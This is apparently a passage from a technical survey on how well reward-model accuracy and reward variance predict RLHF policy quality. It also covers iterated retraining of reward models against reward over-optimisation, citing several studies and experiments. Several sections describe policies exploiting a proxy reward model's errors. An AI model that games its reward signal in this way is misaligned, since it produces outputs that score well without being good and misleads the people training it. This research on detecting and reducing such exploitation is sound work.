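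Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of proxy and gold models. For each pair, they divided the gold-score gain of a policy optimised against the proxy by the gain of one optimised against the gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. They also ranked the policies and calculated the mean reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate proxy. Under PPO this was 0.52, close to the 0.5 that policy would score if it always came second.

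If a reward model's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise, and its scores had correlation $\rho$ with normally distributed gold scores, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi},$$

and the gold score rises $\rho^2$ times as fast as the proxy score. An accuracy of 75% gives $\rho^2 = 0.5$, and 65% gives 0.21, so accuracy alone would determine how much of the apparent gain is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues derived the relationship expected under these assumptions, but found that reward models with similar accuracy over-optimised by quite different amounts. Their errors must therefore have had some structure that accuracy misses.

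The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For PPO, the best pairs had a preferred response ranked near the top by gold score and a rejected one ranked in the middle. Pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for best-of-n. This fits PPO's stronger optimisation, which soon moves the policy to responses that most test pairs don't cover.

### Why small score gaps slow training

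Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model also needs enough reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, this is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's responses. In the second form, $V$ is half the average squared gap between two responses that the policy might write. (The variance in an ensemble is a different quantity, which compares several models' scores for one response.)

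Policy-gradient methods such as PPO change the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. That direction is the gradient

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient of the expected reward is at most $\sqrt{V}$ times the root-mean-square length of $\nabla \log \pi$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward over the policy's responses. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, however well the reward model ranks those responses. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start, because its gradient is zero while the policy and the reference policy are identical.

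Razin and colleagues prove three results:

- The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, with $V$ averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum tenfold. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. The proof shows that low variance also keeps the gradient from growing quickly later.
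- For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve the gold reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate one scores a single good response far above the rest and puts the others in the wrong order.
- The best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model that singles out one excellent response is useful to a policy that sometimes writes it, but gives almost no signal to a policy that practically never does.

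The last two results assume that each response has its own parameter, which can change without affecting the other responses. In a real network, responses share weights, so a reward model that misranks nearly everything would do more harm than these results suggest. With best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, whatever the gaps between its scores.

#### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers (good, fair and poor), which the policy writes equally often at first. Reward model A ranks them correctly but with tiny gaps between their scores, while reward model B scores the poor answer above the fair one. Each training step raises an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) by the answer's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average.

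| | Poor answer | Fair answer | Good answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance | Chance of good answer after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | | | |
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 33.7% |
| Reward model B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 | 52.6% |

In the first step, the good answer's logit rises by 0.0033 with A and by 0.167 with B, which is 50 times as much. Average true quality initially rises 35 times as fast with B as with A.

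With a KL penalty, A's small reward gap limits the final policy as well as slowing early training. At $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy under A writes the good answer only 40% of the time, because a gap of 0.02 is too small to offset the penalty for moving far from the starting policy. The optimal policy under B writes the good answer almost always. A team that compares reward models at one fixed $\beta$ may therefore reject the more accurate one only because its scores are close together.

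### How normalisation changes the comparison

Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on this prompt reverses the result. A's scores, measured from their average, become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and B's become −0.56, −0.84 and 1.40. Average quality now rises about 25% faster with A than with B. GRPO scales scores this way for every prompt. With two responses per prompt, its advantages are always 1 and −1, so only the ranking matters.

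Razin and colleagues instead normalised each reward model's scores with a single mean and standard deviation, computed over 10 responses to each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, but part of that total is variation between prompts, which can't help a policy choose between responses to the same prompt. The reward variance they report is therefore roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt.

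A reward model can score low on this measure even if it separates responses well, because its average score differs a lot from prompt to prompt. Training on comparisons doesn't constrain those averages, though Razin and colleagues limited them with the same centring penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used. The gold model had a variance of only 0.256, so about three quarters of its total variation was between prompts, and dividing by the total shrank the useful gaps between its scores for responses to the same prompt.

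Multiplying all the scores by a constant isn't a complete remedy. Razin and colleagues point out that it also magnifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and in their preliminary tests rescaling did not change the overall pattern. This may be partly because Adam, the optimiser they used, already adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients. Rescaling also can't correct a reward model that separates responses well on some prompts and barely at all on others.

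### What happened in the experiments

Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained five proxies on its labels. The proxies differed in how many training prompts were paired with responses from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, rather than from the public UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by dividing the gold model's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, so it still ranked the responses to each prompt perfectly.

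| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

When policies were trained with RLOO, using three runs per reward model, the shrunken gold model improved the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the proxies' gold scores levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

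After one epoch, the correlation with the rise in gold score was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, and the artificial one, with perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, lowers the accuracy correlation. In three further set-ups with a 1-billion-parameter policy, variance alone had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the rise in gold score, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 for the rise in proxy score. High variance therefore mainly shows that the policy will change quickly, and accuracy is still needed to tell whether it will improve.

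Public reward models gave similar results. The next table shows each reward model's RewardBench score and the rise in gold score for three 1-billion-parameter policies trained with RLOO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia | Llama 3.2, supervised | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
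| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy had a different best reward model, although the lead on Pythia was within the variation between runs. For each of three policies of about 3 billion parameters, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score also gave the largest average gain. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate reward model and never produced the largest gold gain. It had the highest variance for every policy and its own score rose the most, so a short run judged by the proxy score would have favoured it.

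Policies trained with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with less KL. This matters for over-optimisation because a policy that drifts less is likely to stay closer to responses the reward model can score accurately.

None of these experiments used PPO. The theory covers policy gradients in general, but PPO's value function and batch normalisation could change the size of the effect.

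### The effect on rollout efficiency

Every policy update needs newly generated responses, so a reward model that takes twice as many updates for the same improvement also takes about twice as many rollouts. Razin and colleagues don't report how many rollouts higher variance saves. The clearest waste is on prompts where the reward model gives the responses nearly the same score, because the policy still has to generate them but learns almost nothing from them.

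The type of comparison data also affects reward variance under the policy. Increasing the share of prompts with the policy's own responses from 0% to 75% nearly doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those responses by 6.9 points, while accuracy on UltraFeedback fell by only 3.0 points. Spending part of a labelling budget on the policy's responses may therefore improve both label efficiency and rollout efficiency. A warm start can also raise accuracy, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on this variance.

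### Benchmark scores and PPO results

*RewardBench 2* gives the most direct comparison of benchmark scores with PPO results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. On a separate set of questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model does well if it scores the right answers above the wrong ones by more than the right answers differ among themselves. This test is a useful complement to reward variance, which also rises when a reward model strongly prefers some answers to others that are equally good.

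The benchmark predicted best-of-16 performance well. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks.

The team then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO at $\beta = 0.05$. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

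| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with prompts like PPO's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with prompts from another dataset | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

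The benchmark identified the very poor reward models, but above a score of about 50 it no longer predicted which of the matched reward models would produce the best policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, while the top scorer in that group, at 68.7, produced a policy almost a point worse. The PPO figures come from the best checkpoint across several settings, so they leave out any later decline. Two reward models whose policies reached the same peak could still have differed in how soon over-optimisation began.

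#### When the reward model and policy don't match

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark and best-of-16 results but improved the PPO policy by at most 2.3 points. One of them scored 9.4 points higher on the benchmark than a Tulu-based model trained with the same comparisons, learning rate and number of epochs, but the policy trained with it scored 3.1 points lower. A weaker KL penalty did not eliminate this difference.

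Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model, so this mismatch comes from later training. The team did not test reward models from a different model family, because PPO is harder to implement when the reward model and policy use different tokenisers.

*RewardBench 2* doesn't establish why the mismatch was so harmful. One possible cause is that PPO often initialises the value network from the reward model, so a mismatched reward model may also give the value network a poor start. Razin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Gemma-based reward models improved Pythia and Llama policies under RLOO, which has no value network. But their experiments also used different data and measured success with a gold reward model instead of benchmark tasks.

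Mixing base models in an ensemble may reduce shared errors, but this result suggests that a team using PPO should first check each member with the team's own policy. For a single reward model, *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the training recipe of a high-scoring model rather than downloading the model itself. The team would then apply that recipe to its own supervised model, using prompts similar to those in its PPO run.

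### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Yanjun Chen, Dawei Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 policies of three sizes to write long answers to factual questions. Each reward model scored relevance, factuality or completeness and was built on Longformer, a network suited to long texts. The reward models were trained for different lengths of time, and their accuracies ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

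The evidence for a general paradox is weak. The judges were other reward models with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely better than the best candidates, so they could easily have ranked similar policies wrongly. The listed settings give one random seed. Even if accuracy made no difference, the winner would usually come from the middle of the accuracy range, because there are many intermediate candidates and only one most accurate candidate.

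Reward variance explains only part of the result. For relevance, the best reward model gave higher and more varied scores than the most accurate one, as Razin and colleagues' theory would suggest. But for factuality, the best model's scores varied less than those of the most accurate one.

### Benchmarks designed to predict the policy

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict more directly how well a reward model will work in RLHF, using a large set of human preferences and a set of questions with checkable answers. *RewardBench 2* ran the same 17 reward models on these tests and found a similar failure. The three Llama-based models scored highest on the checkable questions, at 63.7 to 64.6, compared with 57.5 to 61.6 for the nine matched models, but they produced worse PPO policies.

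Better test pairs make a reward model's test score a somewhat better predictor of the policy's quality. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduces RewardMATH, which compares one correct solution with several incorrect ones and avoids obvious differences in style between them. In gold-reward experiments with best-of-n and PPO, RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the optimised policies' results, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. Wen, Lou and colleagues likewise found that, for a fixed labelling budget, test sets with more responses per prompt predicted the policy's quality better than test sets with more prompts.

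Sunghwan Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, judge benchmark designs by how well they track over-optimisation, but advise against making that the only goal. A reward model that gives every response the same score, for example, can never cause over-optimisation because it never changes the policy, so a useful benchmark must also measure whether a reward model improves the policy.

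### A selection procedure

These results suggest first removing weak reward models with tests that need little compute, then running PPO with only the last two or three. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, so the sample sizes below are only rough guides.

1. Measure accuracy on the policy's own samples. Take prompts from the PPO training set, sample several responses to each and have people rank them, with enough good responses to compare the best with the middling. On 500 pairs, two reward models that disagree on 30% of them have a standard error of about 2.4 points on the difference in accuracy, so small leads mean little. Wen, Lou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own responses, but their candidates differed only in label noise. Razin and colleagues' candidates learned from different kinds of responses, and there the two accuracies moved in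 opposite directions.

2. Calculate reward variance on the same kind of samples, which needs no labels. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts should be enough. Centre the scores within each prompt before comparing candidates, put the remaining gaps on a common scale, and count the prompts where a candidate hardly separates the responses at all. Use this to reject candidates that give too little signal, not to pick the one with the largest spread.

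3. Run best-of-n with 16 to 64 samples and have an independent judge compare the selected responses with random ones. A candidate that fails here is unlikely to do better under PPO. Passing is weaker evidence, because the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* passed easily.

4. Give the remaining candidates a short PPO trial with the intended policy, the same prompts and at least two seeds. Adjust $\beta$ for each candidate, since the same value restrains a policy more when score gaps are small. A very short trial favours high variance over accuracy, so it should continue until the independent score levels off or falls. Removing the KL penalty from the trial can bring that point forward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this didn't change the gold score at a given KL.

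5. Choose between the finalists with a judge that shares neither their training data nor, if possible, their base model. Plot its verdicts against KL for several checkpoints, and have people read a sample of the responses from each. If two candidates reach a similar peak, prefer the one whose quality falls more slowly afterwards, because the full PPO run may go further than the trial did.

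## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Even a carefully chosen reward model faces distribution shift once PPO changes the policy. To address this, a team using iterated RLHF runs PPO, has people compare responses from the new policy, retrains the reward model on those comparisons and runs PPO again. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting weekly batches of comparisons of responses from its latest chat model.

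### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early use of the method. The reward models for helpfulness were very well calibrated on ordinary pairs but less accurate when both responses had high scores, and PPO trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues give three reasons for the drop in accuracy: good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores lie closer together, and the training data contained few of them. New comparisons can fix only the shortage of data.

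The team began with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from its initial assistant and added 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 samples. It then collected 22,000 more from policies trained with PPO, replacing these policies roughly every week for five weeks. Each time, it trained a new reward model and a new policy on all the data so far instead of continuing with the old ones. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team used several policies at once.

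People clearly preferred the resulting policies, but these had more data and better PPO settings than the earlier ones. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with 52-billion-parameter models. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 original comparisons and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. With the same PPO settings for both, people clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

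This is good evidence that a fixed number of labels works better when some of them are on responses from improved policies. It doesn't isolate the effect of repeated PPO rounds, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. The labellers may also have become more skilled during the project, which would favour the later data. The problem at high scores also remained, since the final reward model predicted 74% of people's choices between the initial assistant's responses but only 67% between responses from the PPO policies.

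### A test of iterated RLHF with a gold reward

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied over-optimisation across rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They used the AlpacaFarm instructions and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

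In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a reward model on these labels for five epochs and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, which subtracts 0.02 from the reward at a KL divergence of 200 nats, so preventing over-optimisation depended almost entirely on the reward model. They ran eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four, and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

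#### Which comparisons to train on

They compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. In the fourth round, they trained one reward model on the latest 1,000 comparisons, another on 1,000 drawn equally from all four rounds, and a third on all 4,000. They restarted the policy from the supervised model every time.

Under all three options, the fourth round was much better than the first. The first-round policy's gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats, while the fourth-round policies' scores did not. The reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more training data than the first one, so its advantage must come from training on a later policy's responses.

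Pooling all the data did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Most of the extra benefit probably came from the amount of data, since the sampled set, which had the same mixture of rounds as the pooled set but a quarter of the comparisons, did only slightly better than the latest 1,000 comparisons. Ensuring that the sample covered every instruction once also made little difference.

These datasets are very small. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing, so a team that starts with tens of thousands may gain less from pooling.

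#### Reusing the old reward models

Another option is to keep the old reward models instead of their data. Wolf and colleagues tried taking the mean and the minimum of the scores from every round's reward model. They also tried averaging the models' weights, as Ramé and colleagues had done within a single round. At 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest reward model alone, and all did worse than pooling the data. At 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum improved the most and came close to pooling by the fourth round.

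A likely reason is that the members were trained on different policies' responses. The first-round reward model was never trained on text like the fourth-round policy's, yet its score makes up a quarter of the mean. A larger reward model may generalise better to other rounds' responses, which would make its score more useful. Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which members trained on different responses are less likely to share. Pooling avoids both problems because a single network learns from all the comparisons, although each round then takes longer to train.

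#### Why the gains faded

For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. With pooled data, the second round doubles the training set but the fourth adds only a third. The gains also faded for methods that kept the dataset the same size, so slower data growth can't be the whole explanation. The gap between proxy and gold scores had also narrowed by then, leaving less for another round to correct.

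Gao and colleagues had predicted that iteration would reduce the errors that come from unfamiliar responses, but not the loss from selecting responses with favourable noise. Their fitted curve for reinforcement learning suggests why. Suppose a policy covers a distance $d$ (the square root of the KL) in $k$ equal stretches, with a new reward model for each, and every stretch follows the curve from its beginning. The total gold score is then

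$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

Retraining offsets part of the $\beta$ term, which describes how the reward model's errors grow with distance. It leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so it does not correct for independent noise, which lowers $\alpha$. With the earlier illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, splitting the distance into four equal stretches and retraining between them would raise the gold score at $d = 4.48$ from 1.8 to 4.3. Real gains should be smaller, because the calculation assumes that improving a good policy is as easy as improving a poor one, and that each round continues from the last policy, which worked badly in practice.

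#### Where the policy should start

Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each round's policy: the supervised model, the previous round's final policy, and a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous one over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold scores stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Averaging the weights gave steady improvement, particularly with the larger reward models, but the seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

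Wolf and colleagues attribute the poor recovery partly to low entropy, meaning that a policy writes much the same response every time after long training. Razin and colleagues' theory implies that PPO then has almost no score differences to learn from. Similar responses also make poor comparisons, because if both contain the same empty phrase, the label can't show that the phrase is bad. Both responses in Wolf and colleagues' pairs came from the current policy, whereas Anthropic's labellers sometimes compared responses from two different models. Pairing a new policy's response with one from the supervised model would expose a flaw like the empty phrase.

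Restarting the policy each round allows the bad policy's outputs to be used to train the reward model, without the next policy having to unlearn the bad behaviour. But each round then uses some of its PPO steps to relearn what the last policy already did well.

#### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores as well as the averages. They scaled both sets of scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

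$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(r, r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(g, g')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r, g)],$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are randomly chosen proxy scores, $g$ and $g'$ are gold scores, and $k(a, b)$ is a measure of similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two scores move apart. Suppose the proxy gives half the responses −1 and half +1, while the gold model gives 80% of them −0.5 and 20% of them +2. The means and variances match, but with $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$ the squared discrepancy is 0.17, because only the gold model singles out a few excellent responses.

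In every round, the discrepancy fell at first and then rose at high KL, with the fastest rise in the first round. Even in later rounds, when the average proxy and gold scores nearly matched, their distributions became more different as the policy drifted.

However, the measure never compares the two scores for the same response, so it can miss ranking errors. If the gold model scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the proxy scores them 3, 2 and 1, the discrepancy is zero even though the ranking is reversed. A low discrepancy therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward model. Training on only the latest comparisons gave a consistently low discrepancy in the fourth round, but pooling produced better policies.

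### Starting from the previous round's reward model

Wolf and colleagues started the reward model from the same base weights with a new random head in every round, so their results don't show whether it would be better to start from the previous round's reward model. Such a warm start would save training time. Over four equal rounds, rebuilding the model on pooled data means processing ten rounds' worth of comparisons per epoch, compared with four if each round trained only on its new data.

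The closest test is by Asghari and colleagues, who used simulated labels and a variant of REINFORCE. Their periodic method collected 25,600 comparisons at a time using the policy, then restarted both the reward model and the policy from their original weights and trained them on all the data so far. Their online method instead continued training both networks from their current weights. Both methods did much better than training once on responses from the initial policy. But the online method also keeps the policy's current weights and gets new data 400 times as often, so comparing the two methods can't isolate the effect of the reward model's starting weights.

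*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses theoretically a simpler case, in which the features are fixed and the reward model learns only a linear head. The method updates the head once for each new comparison, without storing the old ones. When a team chooses comparisons as it goes, total computing time grows in proportion to the number of comparisons $T$, instead of roughly $T^2 \log T$ for refitting on all the data each time. Because the loss is convex here, starting from the old weights can't leave the model stuck in a poor local minimum, but this isn't guaranteed when the whole network is trained.

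#### Evidence from image classifiers

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that warm starts can make a network generalise worse. They trained an image classifier on half of a dataset, then continued on the full dataset. On CIFAR-10, the warm-started network reached 74.4% accuracy on new images, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the full dataset from random weights. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. Both networks fitted the training images equally well, so training accuracy did not reveal the difference. Warm starting did not significantly harm logistic regression, which is convex like Li and colleagues' problem.

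A few epochs on the first half were enough to cause damage. Ash and Adams found settings that removed it, but the warm-started network then took about as long to train as a new one. Their remedy is to shrink every weight towards zero and add a little noise before each round:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

Shrinking makes the network less confident while mostly preserving its predictions. Old examples then produce larger gradients again, so new ones no longer dominate training. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the network matched the accuracy of one trained from scratch and learned much faster.

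These results may not carry over to reward models. In RLHF, even a restarted reward model begins as a pretrained language model rather than with random weights. Ash and Adams also trained their classifiers until they fitted the data completely, whereas Anthropic's reward models typically saw each comparison once. Ash and Adams found that starting from a model trained on a related task often helps when new data are scarce and hurts when they are plentiful, which resembles the shrinking benefit of forum pretraining in *WorldPM*.

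Shrinking a language model's weights towards zero would probably damage what it learned in pretraining. A more natural version for reward models would shrink them towards the base weights $\phi_0$:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi_0 + \lambda\,(\phi_{\text{previous}} - \phi_0) + \text{noise}.$$

Nobody seems to have compared warm-starting the reward model from its previous version with restarting from the base weights on pooled data. Warm-starting a reward model also has a risk that image classifiers don't face. The last policy was trained specifically to exploit the previous reward model's errors, and a warm start carries those errors into the new model, where the new preference comparisons must correct them. Until someone tests the two approaches, restarting is the safer choice, and the extra compute is usually small compared with what PPO uses.

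### When the loop reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) warn in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining itself can go wrong because the policy determines the reward model's next training set. PPO treats the reward model as fixed and ignores this influence. They propose adding a term to the reward for how each response would change the reward model.

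A simplified version shows what the term does. Suppose the reward model learns from numerical ratings with loss $\tfrac12(r - U)^2$, where $U$ is a response's true quality. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(r - U)\nabla r$, which changes the response's own score by about

$$-\eta\,(r - U)\,\lVert\nabla r\rVert^2.$$

The change that retraining makes to a response's score is negative if the response was overrated and positive if it was underrated. Adding a multiple of this change to the reward steers the policy away from responses whose scores the next retraining would lower. True quality is unknown in practice, but a team can compare a response's scores under the last two versions of the reward model. A lower score under the newer version suggests that the older one overrated the response.

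It is less obvious why ordinary retraining would make errors worse, since an accurate label on an overrated response lowers that response's score. In Gauthier and colleagues' small simulations, the collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. Correcting such a model's score for one response can make it overrate others, which the policy then learns to produce. This may be one reason why larger reward models helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

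The language-model test used best-of-8 sampling and fine-tuned the policy on each selected response, without PPO. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and only the reward model's head was trainable. On 817 questions, the version that compares successive reward models won 242 times against standard retraining, lost 201 times and tied 374 times. A version that used the labelling model's preferences to choose responses won by 440 to 256, but the standard method had no access to those preferences. Both corrections also depend on the labels being right. If labellers share a preference for confident mistakes, the added term will favour those mistakes, because retraining would raise their scores.

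### Another round or a larger first dataset

A team with a budget of 4,000 labels could collect them all on the supervised model's responses or spread them over four rounds. Wolf and colleagues did not train a first-round reward model on 4,000 comparisons, so their pooled result doesn't show which is better. Anthropic's controlled comparison and Asghari and colleagues' experiments with the periodic method both held the number of labels equal, and both favoured collecting some of them on responses from improved policies. Neither shows how many labels one extra round is worth.

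Retraining in rounds saves labels but takes more computing and time. Stiennon and colleagues used 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, so four rounds at that scale would take 1,280 GPU-days. Labellers also have to wait for each new policy. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow for these reasons. A first dataset large enough to train a usable reward model, followed by two or three smaller rounds, fits the evidence better than either extreme, though the best split depends on the relative prices of labels and computing.

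*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes two kinds of reward-model update that the developers of InternLM2, a Chinese language model, used alongside PPO. In the fast one, they collected targeted comparisons as soon as they noticed the policy exploiting the reward model. The slow one covered responses from the newest models. They combined thousands of new comparisons with all the earlier human preference data. The targeted comparisons need few labels, but they help only with exploits that somebody has noticed.

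Some methods update the reward model without new human labels. Reward Learning on Policy, from 2024, retrains it on the current policy's responses, for example using model-generated labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write than the policy that produced them was. This focuses the reward model on the kind of text it now has to score, but only if the old data contain such text. The weights can also become extreme once the policy has drifted far, so that a few comparisons determine the reward model. Reweighting is therefore better suited to short periods between rounds of labelling than to replacing those rounds.
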